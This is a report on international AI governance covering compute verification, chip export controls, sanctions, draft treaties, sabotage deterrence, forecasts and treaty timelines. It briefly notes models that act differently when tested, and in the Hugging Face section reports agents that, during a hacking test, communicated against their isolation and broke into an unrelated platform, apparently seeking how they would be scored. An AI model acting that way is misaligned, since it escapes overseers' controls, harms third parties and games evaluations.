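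Trained models are easier to spread than any bomb material, because a developer can copy a model's weights and keep the original, whereas a country that gives away plutonium has less of it. The files for a frontier model can reach terabytes, which may make theft somewhat easier to notice, as Ansari says, but inspectors cannot find out how many copies exist by counting chips. They would therefore have to raise the alarm during training. Daley also argues that if inspectors discover a forbidden run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, they are too late to give warning.

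Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are largely beyond this kind of control. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the platform Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that removing a model's safety guardrails takes negligible compute. A limit on running models would also be harder to verify than a limit on training them. Some models perform better when they use more computing on each answer, which leaves no new training run for inspectors to find. Ansari found almost no research on how to govern this.

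Commercial and military secrecy was a problem for nuclear inspectors too. Daley recounts that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but every inspection was also a chance to spy. The treaty the two sides signed that year left out underground tests. An inspector checking one AI training run might likewise learn how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are, and how a company organises its most valuable work.

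Cryptography may provide a way round this. Lawfare describes techniques that let one state run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to another without revealing the data. Amodo suggests checking only narrow claims, such as that a cluster is running existing models and not training new ones. Daley warns that years of narrow answers could add up to a detailed picture, especially once better AI analyses them, and thinks it is still conjecture that such methods would protect secrets from another state. If they don't, governments will restrict what inspectors see, and opponents of the treaty can then object that nobody can verify it properly.

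### Counting chips but not capabilities

Inspectors can count chips, but no instrument measures what an AI system can do. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that this undermines the idea of an IAEA for AI. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes however powerful a reactor is, but AI examiners may have to assess a system more capable than they are. A test can reveal that a model has a dangerous ability, but the model may still have that ability if the test doesn't reveal it. Some models can also tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

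One argument for counting chips is that nuclear inspectors don't measure capability either. They can't tell whether a country's physicists know how to design a bomb, so they monitor the fissile material that any bomb needs. The argument holds as long as inspectors know how much material is dangerous. That amount is fairly well established for plutonium, but the dangerous number of chips depends on AI research that is still moving quickly, so inspectors would need a technical body with the authority to revise the limit between treaty conferences.

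Testing models can still help inspectors, even if passing a test proves little. Scher suggests examining models for improvements that a developer's declared work cannot explain. An unexplained jump in ability would justify looking more closely at that developer's chips and staff, much as nuclear inspectors in Iran asked more questions after finding an unexpected particle on a cotton cloth. This would work best on models that developers release or submit for testing, and much less well on models that a government keeps secret.

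Daley also defends compute as a warning indicator, because a large training run is an industrial operation that leaves evidence before the model is finished. In Daley's example agreement, the United States and China would declare any training run above a threshold in advance and let a joint secretariat monitor it, but neither would have to stop training. An outdated threshold would be less dangerous in this agreement than in a ban, because governments would miss some warnings but would not be relying on the threshold to prevent dangerous systems.

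## Enforcement, and states that stay outside

The United States and China, acting together, could probably make almost any other state respect a limit on AI, mainly by cutting off its supply of chips, but nobody could do the same to either of them. The 2022 survey included measures for states outside a treaty in its description of strong governance. A treaty does not bind those states, so the measures would have to rely on pressure or rewards.

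| Tool | Who must act | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared benefits | States with chips and models to offer | Money, and the spread of AI capability | A state that wants frontier AI of its own |
| Denial of chips and cloud services | The few states in the chip supply chain | Lost sales | Smuggling, or a rival with its own chip factories |
| Sanctions | The target's main trading partners | Lost trade and retaliation | A partner that keeps trading |
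| Security Council action | Nine of 15 members, with no veto | Concessions to reluctant members | The five permanent members and states they protect |
| Sabotage or force | A state with the means and the will | Risk of war | Hidden sites and nuclear-armed targets |

### Sharing the benefits

A state that will never build a frontier model gives up little by promising not to, so a fairly small reward might persuade it to sign. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes two possible rewards: a part in a joint international laboratory, and a share of AI technology for states behind the frontier. Leading states might also favour sharing technology because it could bring their companies new customers. One proposal would also penalise states that stay out by requiring certified states to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

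Many governments have reason to be interested. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud regions, where customers can rent computing power, in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the processors that AI needs. The United States and China together had 49 regions with such processors, and the rest of the world had 52.

Sharing technology with member states is also risky, because a state could join, use its membership to build a chip industry and then leave, much as North Korea did with nuclear technology. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would therefore be more cautious about chipmaking machines than about AI chips, which members could buy fairly freely because they last only a few years.

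The offer also has to compete with open-weight models, which are free to download. Gomes regards these models as one of the main ways for poorer countries to build AI they control, and a government that can use one has less reason to accept limits in return for cloud access. If the treaty restricted open-weight models too, these countries would lose some of the access they already have. Gomes expects restrictions without a good alternative to push users towards providers that nobody monitors.

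### Cutting off the chips

Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and probably only two or three plants can run the process used to make most of them, according to Scher and colleagues. Since Taiwan's TSMC and the Dutch firm ASML dominate production, the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands could deny new chips to most countries without anyone else's help.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, that would use this power. Its members would not export large quantities of the best chips to any state that had not complied with the safeguards of an international AI agency. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, members would also normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders. If that failed, members could stop outsiders from renting chips in foreign data centres, or even from using finished models over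 the internet. The members' own companies would lose more customers with each step.

The nearest existing arrangement is much looser. On 15 November 2026 the US State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration, which ten members of Pax Silica had signed: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. VOA reported that they promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, energy supplies and networks that AI supply chains need. Taiwan and the Netherlands take part in Pax Silica but did not sign.

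The declaration aims to secure supplies, so it doesn't make access to chips depend on accepting limits on AI. Bean reports in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics call the whole initiative non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. The State Department has said the initiative isn't meant to isolate any country, but the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes it as a coalition to compete with China.

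The day after the announcement, the US Commerce Department released an export rule with more force. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but they had been renting them in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies from China, Macau or 21 other countries more than a set amount of computing power.

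That amount equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed earlier, they could complete 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, about a fortieth of a 10²⁶-operation run. Data centres that already provide more computing power than 750 H100s have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

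The rule shows how one government can impose limits in countries that have not agreed to them. It covers even chips already installed in foreign data centres (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). A Malaysian operator, for example, needs US permission to start renting such chips to a Chinese company above the limit. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions. Friendly governments are not exempt. One day after Singapore was announced as a signatory of the San Francisco Declaration, the rule listed it among five countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

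The rule may not survive in court. The Commerce Department had previously told companies that its export controls did not cover providing computing power as a service. It had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it thought it needed a new law, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Enforcement is another weakness. Avellar and Grunewald say the office responsible is short of money and relies on outdated technology. In a 2026 case, US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors say the scheme used dummy servers with copied serial numbers to fool inspectors, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Gomes mentions another network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October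 2024 and May 2025. At 2025 prices, that would buy roughly 5,000 H100s, nearly seven times the number the new rule lets a data centre rent to Chinese companies without a licence.

### Do controls make a deal with China harder?

Chip controls could help bring about an agreement by preserving the American lead, which would let the United States slow down without immediately falling behind. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts that lead at around seven months and predicts that states' incentives will depend heavily on its size. Controls also give the United States something to offer in negotiations. Avellar and Grunewald point out that governments could test inspection methods on exported chips now and use those methods for an international agreement later.

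The case against chip export controls starts with the race model of Roussel and colleagues, in which the state that is behind has more reason to race. If that is right, controls that widen the gap make China less willing to pause. They also give it a reason to build its own chips. Nvidia's H200 is the best chip China can buy under licence, but US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of them while it tried to develop its own industry, according to The Straits Times. He thought that industry was probably many years behind. If it catches up, the United States will no longer be able to threaten to cut China off or easily count its new chips.

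Despite the new controls, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that week, and Bessent afterwards announced an understanding on military AI. Modest agreements can evidently survive such controls. A real limit on frontier models would require much more of China, and it is hard to see why Beijing would accept one while Washington treated China as the main target of the chip controls. Controls would help most if the United States offered to lift them in return for inspections.

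### Sanctions and the Security Council

How well sanctions work depends on whether the target's main trading partners join them. Few countries could hold out for long if the United States and China both stopped trading with them, but either would find it very expensive to sanction the other. China, for example, refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. A determined government may also put up with the hardship. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

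The UN Security Council can bind states that have rejected a treaty, because every UN member has agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. It imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after the country left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2004 its Resolution 1540 required every state to adopt laws to stop terrorists from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. A similar resolution could require all states to register their large data centres.

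But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto such a resolution. The Council could therefore extend a deal between the United States and China to the rest of the world if the other three did not veto it, but it could not impose a deal on either country. Permanent members can also use their vetoes to protect other states, as Russia and China can now do for Iran.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

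The most detailed proposal combines nearly all of these tools. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²², and restrict research that would make AI more capable. Any group of more than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations.

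Only members could own AI chips. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over its larger groups of chips and its chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable. If the departing state complied, this would close the loophole that North Korea used. Scher and colleagues also suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips.

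If a state, member or not, still tried to build superintelligence, any member could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, members would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. They would also agree not to treat a justified strike as aggression.

The draft justifies such strikes by the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but this is a weak basis. The article covers armed attacks, and training a model is not one. A state outside the treaty would not have agreed to its definition of aggression, and could treat a strike as an act of war. Few governments would take that risk against a country with nuclear weapons, such as Russia.

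The draft is also weak against its two leaders, the United States and China, because either could block a challenge inspection of its own sites. Every such inspection needs consensus in an Executive Council that would at first have only those two members. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused state no such veto. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this with permanent monitoring of declared data centres and a large role for each country's intelligence services. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for the agreement, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

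### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that rivals could restrain each other without a treaty. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), as they call it, each state would threaten to sabotage any rival's project that looked likely to produce superintelligence. The sabotage would start with covert interference and, if the rival persisted, escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and eventually wider hostilities. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives fully automated AI research as an example of what should trigger sabotage.

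Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a state that stops its project loses it, just as it would if the project were sabotaged. Suppose the project is worth 10. A state that stops loses 10, while one that carries on with an 80 per cent chance of sabotage loses 8 on average. If the attack also destroyed something else worth 5, the average loss from carrying on would be 12, and stopping would be the better choice. But the attacker would then have to threaten more than the AI project, which makes war more likely.

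MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) questions whether sabotage could stop a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI developers can also restore a saved copy of their model. Automation of AI research may advance in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack, and a rival would struggle to observe them from outside. Under the MAIM proposal, threats would give states the leverage to demand inspections, but it is hard for a state to make a threat credible before it can see whether the other side has crossed the line.

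Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even if it only slows a rival down, and that states would probably have months or years to respond once AI research was fully automated. They add that deterrence can work without a precise threshold for retaliation. They point out that American generals have suggested they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly which attacks would count. The point about delay is a fair answer if the aim is to buy time for an agreement. The comparison with cyberattacks is less convincing, because a country knows when its power grid has failed, but a secret research project may leave no visible damage.

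Deterrence also requires laboratories to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing their models, yet open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them, according to Barnett and Scher (2025) in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They rate the risk of war as high under this arrangement and low under an agreed halt. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that deterrence would be temporary, because better chips and algorithms would undermine it. It also finds that an unrestrained race raises the risk of nuclear escalation, but does not determine whether deterrence or such a race is more dangerous.

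Hendrycks and Khoja compare their proposal to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and Scher and colleagues cite the strikes of June 2025 as a precedent for Protective Actions. But inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after those strikes, and bombing a data centre could likewise lead a government to hide its remaining chips and expel the inspectors counting them.

### Who controls the enforcers?

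Any regime strong enough to compel every state would be dangerous in the wrong hands. A government could use a list of AI researchers to silence critics, or a remote off switch to cripple another country's economy. The United States and China could also set limits on AI that suit themselves and keep other countries behind, as critics say the nuclear powers did with nuclear weapons.

Scher and colleagues accept that parts of their draft could help an authoritarian government, but argue that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement perhaps one to ten people could end up in control of superintelligence. But six months earlier, Barnett and Scher had rated the risk of harmful lock-in, which includes permanent authoritarian rule, as medium under both a halt and today's light regulation. They rated the risk higher only for an American national project. So the argument is most persuasive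 if governments would otherwise take over AI development.

As a safeguard, the draft forbids members to use Protective Actions to annex territory or change a regime, and requires them to state publicly what would end the operation. But the Executive Council reviews each action, so the United States and China would be judging their own actions. Adding other countries to the Council would make it harder to capture, but also slower to act if it kept deciding by consensus.

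Another safeguard is to plan how the regime ends. The draft has no expiry date, though Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a multi-year record of solving alignment problems. Somebody would have to decide whether the field had met that condition, and a government that benefited from the restrictions would have a reason to say it had not.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) would build some of the enforcement into the chips themselves, because there is no institution that all the major powers would trust with so much authority. The chips could prove to other states that their owner was following the agreed rules without revealing private data, and could block forbidden workloads. No official could bend the rules in a particular case. But someone would still have to update them, since a limit on compute has to fall as training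 becomes more efficient. If one government controlled the updates, it would have more power than any inspector. If the United States and China both had to approve each change, either could keep an outdated limit in force by refusing.

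## Whether institutions can be built in time

Governments took between about four and 25 years to bring the main treaties on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and the ozone layer into force. Some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, while others expect the biggest changes around 2040 or 2050. If the earlier forecasts are right, governance will probably still be weak, though governments might agree to report accidents. If the later ones are right, governments will have time to set up inspections.

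### When transformative AI might arrive

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development a good deal. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The second milestone is much closer to transformative AI, because a superhuman researcher might at first change little outside the company that built it.

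Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator that examined Anthropic's internal data. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November was under 4 per cent even in the group's most aggressive model.

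The group had already changed its forecast at the end of 2025, when it moved its dates later and its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, spoke of "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. A forecast that has moved by about three years in under a year could easily move again. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who took METR's report just as seriously, still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

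Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects transformative AI to arrive later than Kokotajlo does. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gives more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

They disagree mainly about whether AI could improve itself very quickly without many more chips. Each improvement would speed up the next if better AI kept finding much more efficient ways to use the same chips, but the process would slow if good ideas became harder to find or testing them took ever more computing power. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the case for a slowdown, including evidence from OpenAI that AI could so far automate only short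 pieces of research. Erdil's 20 per cent is still a large risk for governments to be unprepared for.

The latest date, 2050, is the median expert forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026. The institute asked when more than half the panel of experts would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The paper defines this as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, within a cost limit. Some of the wait until 2050 may be time the panel needs to be convinced after such a system exists.

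The panel also answered before METR's report. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies overestimated it slightly. This is a good reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, although 18 months is a short record for judging a forecast 24 years ahead.

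Kapoor and his co-authors give no date, because they expect people and organisations to set the pace of AI's effects. *AI as Normal Technology*, the AI Snake Oil paper that introduced this view, predicted that transformative effects would take decades. In July 2026 the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, from AI as Normal Technology, made an exception for a discontinuity such as AI that improves itself. The two camps therefore disagree less than their dates suggest, since one is forecasting an advance in a laboratory and the other is forecasting AI's spread through society. But some effects that matter to states don't depend on widespread adoption, such as the damage a hacking agent can do on the day someone runs it.

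### How long treaties take

The table shows how long each agreement took to go from its first serious proposal to its entry into force. The last column counts the same interval for AI from the Norwegian and Finnish call of September 2026.

| Agreement | First serious proposal | In force | Years | What existed at that point | Same pace for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | July 1957 | 3.6 | An agency; inspections began in the early 1960s | 2030 |
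| Montreal Protocol | Nordic proposal to limit ozone-depleting gases, April 1983 | January 1989 | 5.7 | Binding limits, no inspectors | 2032 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Irish proposal at the UN, October 1958 | March 1970 | 11.4 | A duty to accept inspection, but France and China stayed out until 1992 | 2038 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Soviet-bloc draft, March 1972 | April 1997 | 25.1 | Binding ban with inspectors | 2051 |

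These figures depend heavily on the starting point. The IAEA took 11 years counting from the 1946 American proposal for an international atomic authority, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took 13 years counting from the American draft of 1984. For AI, one could start in May 2023, when OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. On the shorter count for the IAEA, that body would open in January 2027, but governments haven't begun to draft its statute.

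A treaty takes time to take effect even after governments agree on its text. The IAEA's statute entered into force nine months after governments began signing it, the Montreal Protocol after 15 months, and the Chemical Weapons Convention after more than four years. If a superhuman AI researcher is built in 2027, a large treaty signed in December 2026 would probably enter into force too late.

| Forecast | Precedents whose pace would be fast enough | Level there is time for |
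|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: superhuman AI researcher, 2027 | None | Weak |
| Erdil: full automation, median 2040 | IAEA, Montreal Protocol, Non-Proliferation Treaty | Strong |
| Forecasting Research Institute: general intelligence, median 2050 | The same three; the chemical treaty's pace misses by a year | Strong |
| Kapoor and colleagues: effects spread over decades | Possibly all four | Strong, perhaps built in response to early effects |

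If transformative systems arrived in the early 2030s, the most natural expectation would be capable governance, because governments could have a working agency by then but few inspections. None of these forecasts points most naturally to that outcome. Lighter institutions can appear sooner. Governments agreed in September 2024 to create the UN's scientific panel on AI, and its members took office 17 months later. Laws can take longer, even in a single jurisdiction. The EU's AI Act took over three years to pass, as the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* points out, even though the EU already had a parliament, a court and a civil service.

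Governments would have time to reach these levels if they tried. They could still fail even with 20 years, as they have with inspections for biological weapons. A treaty in force by 2038 would also be strong only if the United States and China had joined it. Under the late forecasts, lack of time is therefore no longer an obstacle to strong governance, but the rivalry between those two states still is.

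### Six months after Chernobyl

Governments can move much faster after a disaster. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. Experts met in Vienna in July to draft a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Governments adopted it on 26 September, and it entered into force on 27 October, six months after the explosion.

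The convention requires a state to tell its neighbours promptly about any nuclear accident that could send significant radiation across a border, and to give the accident's time, place and nature. Accidents with nuclear weapons are exempt, although states may report them voluntarily. The convention could take effect quickly because only three states had to consent. The negotiators could also start from guidelines on reporting such accidents, which the IAEA had published early in 1985.

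Within months of the Chernobyl explosion, countries had a duty to give warning of nuclear accidents, but rules on how to run a reactor safely took much longer. The Convention on Nuclear Safety entered into force in October 1996, ten and a half years after the explosion. Its members report on their own plants and review each other's reports, but it has no inspectors and sets no penalties.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

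In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information on how OpenAI would score the test, rather than for the answers.

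Nobody died, and most people would not have noticed anything. But many agents had cooperated, without permission, against a company that had nothing to do with the test. The incident is a good warning because it revealed a serious weakness before anyone had suffered much harm.

American authorities responded in several ways. According to links collected in Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, METR's Chris Painter testified to the Senate on 30 September about incidents involving agents, the Federal Trade Commission began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers, and leading companies made safety commitments at the White House. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, arguing that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

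Governments had produced the UN panel's brief, the Norwegian and Finnish call, the Paris Call and an agreement between the United States and China to set up an incident channel. It is hard to tell how much of this the break-in caused, since the United States and China were already discussing AI in May. By early December, no treaty required developers or governments to report the next break-in. To adopt a convention as quickly as they did after Chernobyl, governments would have to do so by January 2027, and they have no draft.

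The incident helped start a debate about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Amodei cited the break-in, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal. Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Beijing dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". The American and Chinese governments, whose consent mattered most, were less willing to accept a slowdown than the companies that would have had to carry it out.

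### When accidents produce rules

Fallout from Chernobyl reached much of Europe, and governments had to decide whether their citizens could safely drink milk. Every country downwind wanted to be warned of the next accident. The Soviet Union, embarrassed by its silence, could accept a duty to report accidents without closing any reactors. The break-in at Hugging Face gave few governments such an urgent reason to act, and the company responsible was based in a country that opposes international control of AI.

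Whether states adopt a binding safety rule after an accident may depend more on the rule's cost than on the accident's size. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Switzerland proposed a binding amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that could have required expensive improvements to existing reactors. The United States and Russia were among the states that opposed it, and in 2015 the convention's members adopted a declaration with no legal force instead. The accident was huge and very visible, and the IAEA was there to organise a response, but states with many reactors did not want to pay for the rule.

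Agreement about the cause helps too. In August 1986, Soviet experts gave a long account in Vienna of the Chernobyl accident, so other countries could discuss what had gone wrong with the reactor and its operators. People still dispute whether the main cause of the Hugging Face incident was the agents' training or OpenAI's poor security. A government that blames poor security will want to enforce existing laws, while one that blames the training has a stronger reason to want limits on new models.

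A future AI accident would therefore most likely produce a duty to notify, especially if the accident crossed borders and hurt people. A limit on frontier models would require the leading states to give up far more, and would probably need either a much greater shock or a disaster that hit those states. Most of the foreign-policy experts surveyed in 2026 expected a serious accident to make governance more coherent, which could be true even if the accident led only to better reporting.

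Waiting for such an accident is also a poor plan if transformative AI arrives early. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts and superforecasters think a major harmful event caused by AI is more likely than not by 2050. If the chance is 50 per cent and the risk is the same every year, the chance of an event before the end of 2029 is only about 8 per cent. The risk probably rises as AI improves, but then the accident that persuades governments to act may involve systems they can no longer control.

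### Preparing an agreement before the crisis

Governments could negotiate most of an agreement now and sign it only when they need it. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had been discussing a nuclear test ban since 1958, which helped them settle the text of the partial ban in less than two weeks in July 1963. Leaving out underground tests also helped. The treaty was in force by October.

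Officials might draft a treaty for a 90-day halt to AI training above a certain size. They would agree in advance which data centres the halt covered, who would check them and how it would end. If an AI agent then caused a serious accident, leaders would only have to decide whether to use the treaty. International law lets states apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, so they would not have to wait for every parliament to ratify it.

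This is an international version of an if-then commitment, in which a developer promises to adopt certain safety measures if its AI reaches a given dangerous capability. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to work out what governments would need in crises involving loss of control, concentration of power, biology or hacking. In the vast majority of cases, they judged that a government could not use the necessary powers or skills in time unless it had prepared them beforehand. Joint international action ranked near the top under nearly every strategy they considered. Their results are tentative because they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities and did the rating themselves.

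Preparation can also go wrong. Mengesha and colleagues note that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but that the plans did not account for how people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Likewise, a halt on large training runs would do little about a model that someone had already stolen. States might dispute whether the agreed trigger had occurred, particularly if one of them was ahead.

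Still, preparing to slow AI development is much less disruptive than halting it. More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed July's request to the US government for tools to pace AI development. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted the option ready and were not asking anyone to slow down yet. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, also favour early steps that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. Someone who shares Erdil's view that it is too early to pause could also support such preparation.

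### What voluntary delays buy

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait longer, 60 to 90 days at first.

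Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time these measures would buy.

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pre-training | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI progress accelerates | About 2 weeks for a superhuman AI researcher; 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones |

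The six-week delay has such a small effect because research continues during it. Anthropic can keep improving its methods and then train a better model in January than it could have trained in November. A waiting period applies to each new model, so the delays add up. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay. All the figures are very uncertain, and they come from forecasters who expect AI to accelerate its own development very soon.

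Even the 60- to 90-day rule would provide at most five months, while the IAEA took 44 months from proposal to entry into force. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so they could not delay much longer than that on their own without losing their lead. Lifland believes that a safe transition would take many years of slower progress and would therefore probably require an international agreement. But governments may need a slowdown to have time to negotiate that agreement. A short halt that the United States and China had prepared in advance could provide that time, and it would take much less negotiation than a permanent limit.

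Outsiders also cannot check a voluntary delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company decides for itself which research counts as safety work and is exempt from the 14-day rule. The delay itself is probably real, because Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a model by more than a month, and a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that outside monitors of an AI company are not like bank regulators, who are effective because the government can punish a bank. The objection is sound, though delays and outside monitors could still give lawmakers practical experience to build on.

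### The new Congress

Congress could turn some of these voluntary measures into law. Democrats won both houses by wide margins in November 2026 and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, in the newsletter Transformer, says strong AI legislation has become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses.

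Voters were mostly worried about domestic issues such as jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. WGCU reported that voters from both parties opposed unlimited growth in data centres. Trump has promised to keep pushing to build them, but he has become a little more cautious about AI itself. When he announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, he said the technology "may be too super".

A law requiring companies to report serious incidents would be especially useful abroad, because the channel with China depends on the US government knowing about American accidents. Congress could also pay for research on inspection methods. Amodei's proposals include mandatory testing, evaluators with almost the same access as employees, and government power to block dangerous models. A law like this would include the penalties that Karpf finds missing, but it would not slow Chinese developers, and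 its opponents would raise that objection.

Congress cannot negotiate a treaty or make the president sign one. If Trump did sign one, two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it, which would take many Republican votes. He could instead make an executive agreement without the Senate, as President Obama did with the Paris Agreement on climate change. But a later president could withdraw just as easily, as Trump did from the Paris Agreement. Trump's term ends in January 2029. If the AI Futures Project is right, he will still be president when AI takes over AI research. If full automation comes on Erdil's median date, Americans will have voted in three more presidential elections by then.

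## How published scenarios reach each level

In most published scenarios about advanced AI, international governance is weak when the most powerful systems come into use. The few that include inspections usually introduce them after a serious scare and a deal between the United States and China. Their authors say much less about why a scare would persuade two rival governments to accept limits.

### The scenarios compared

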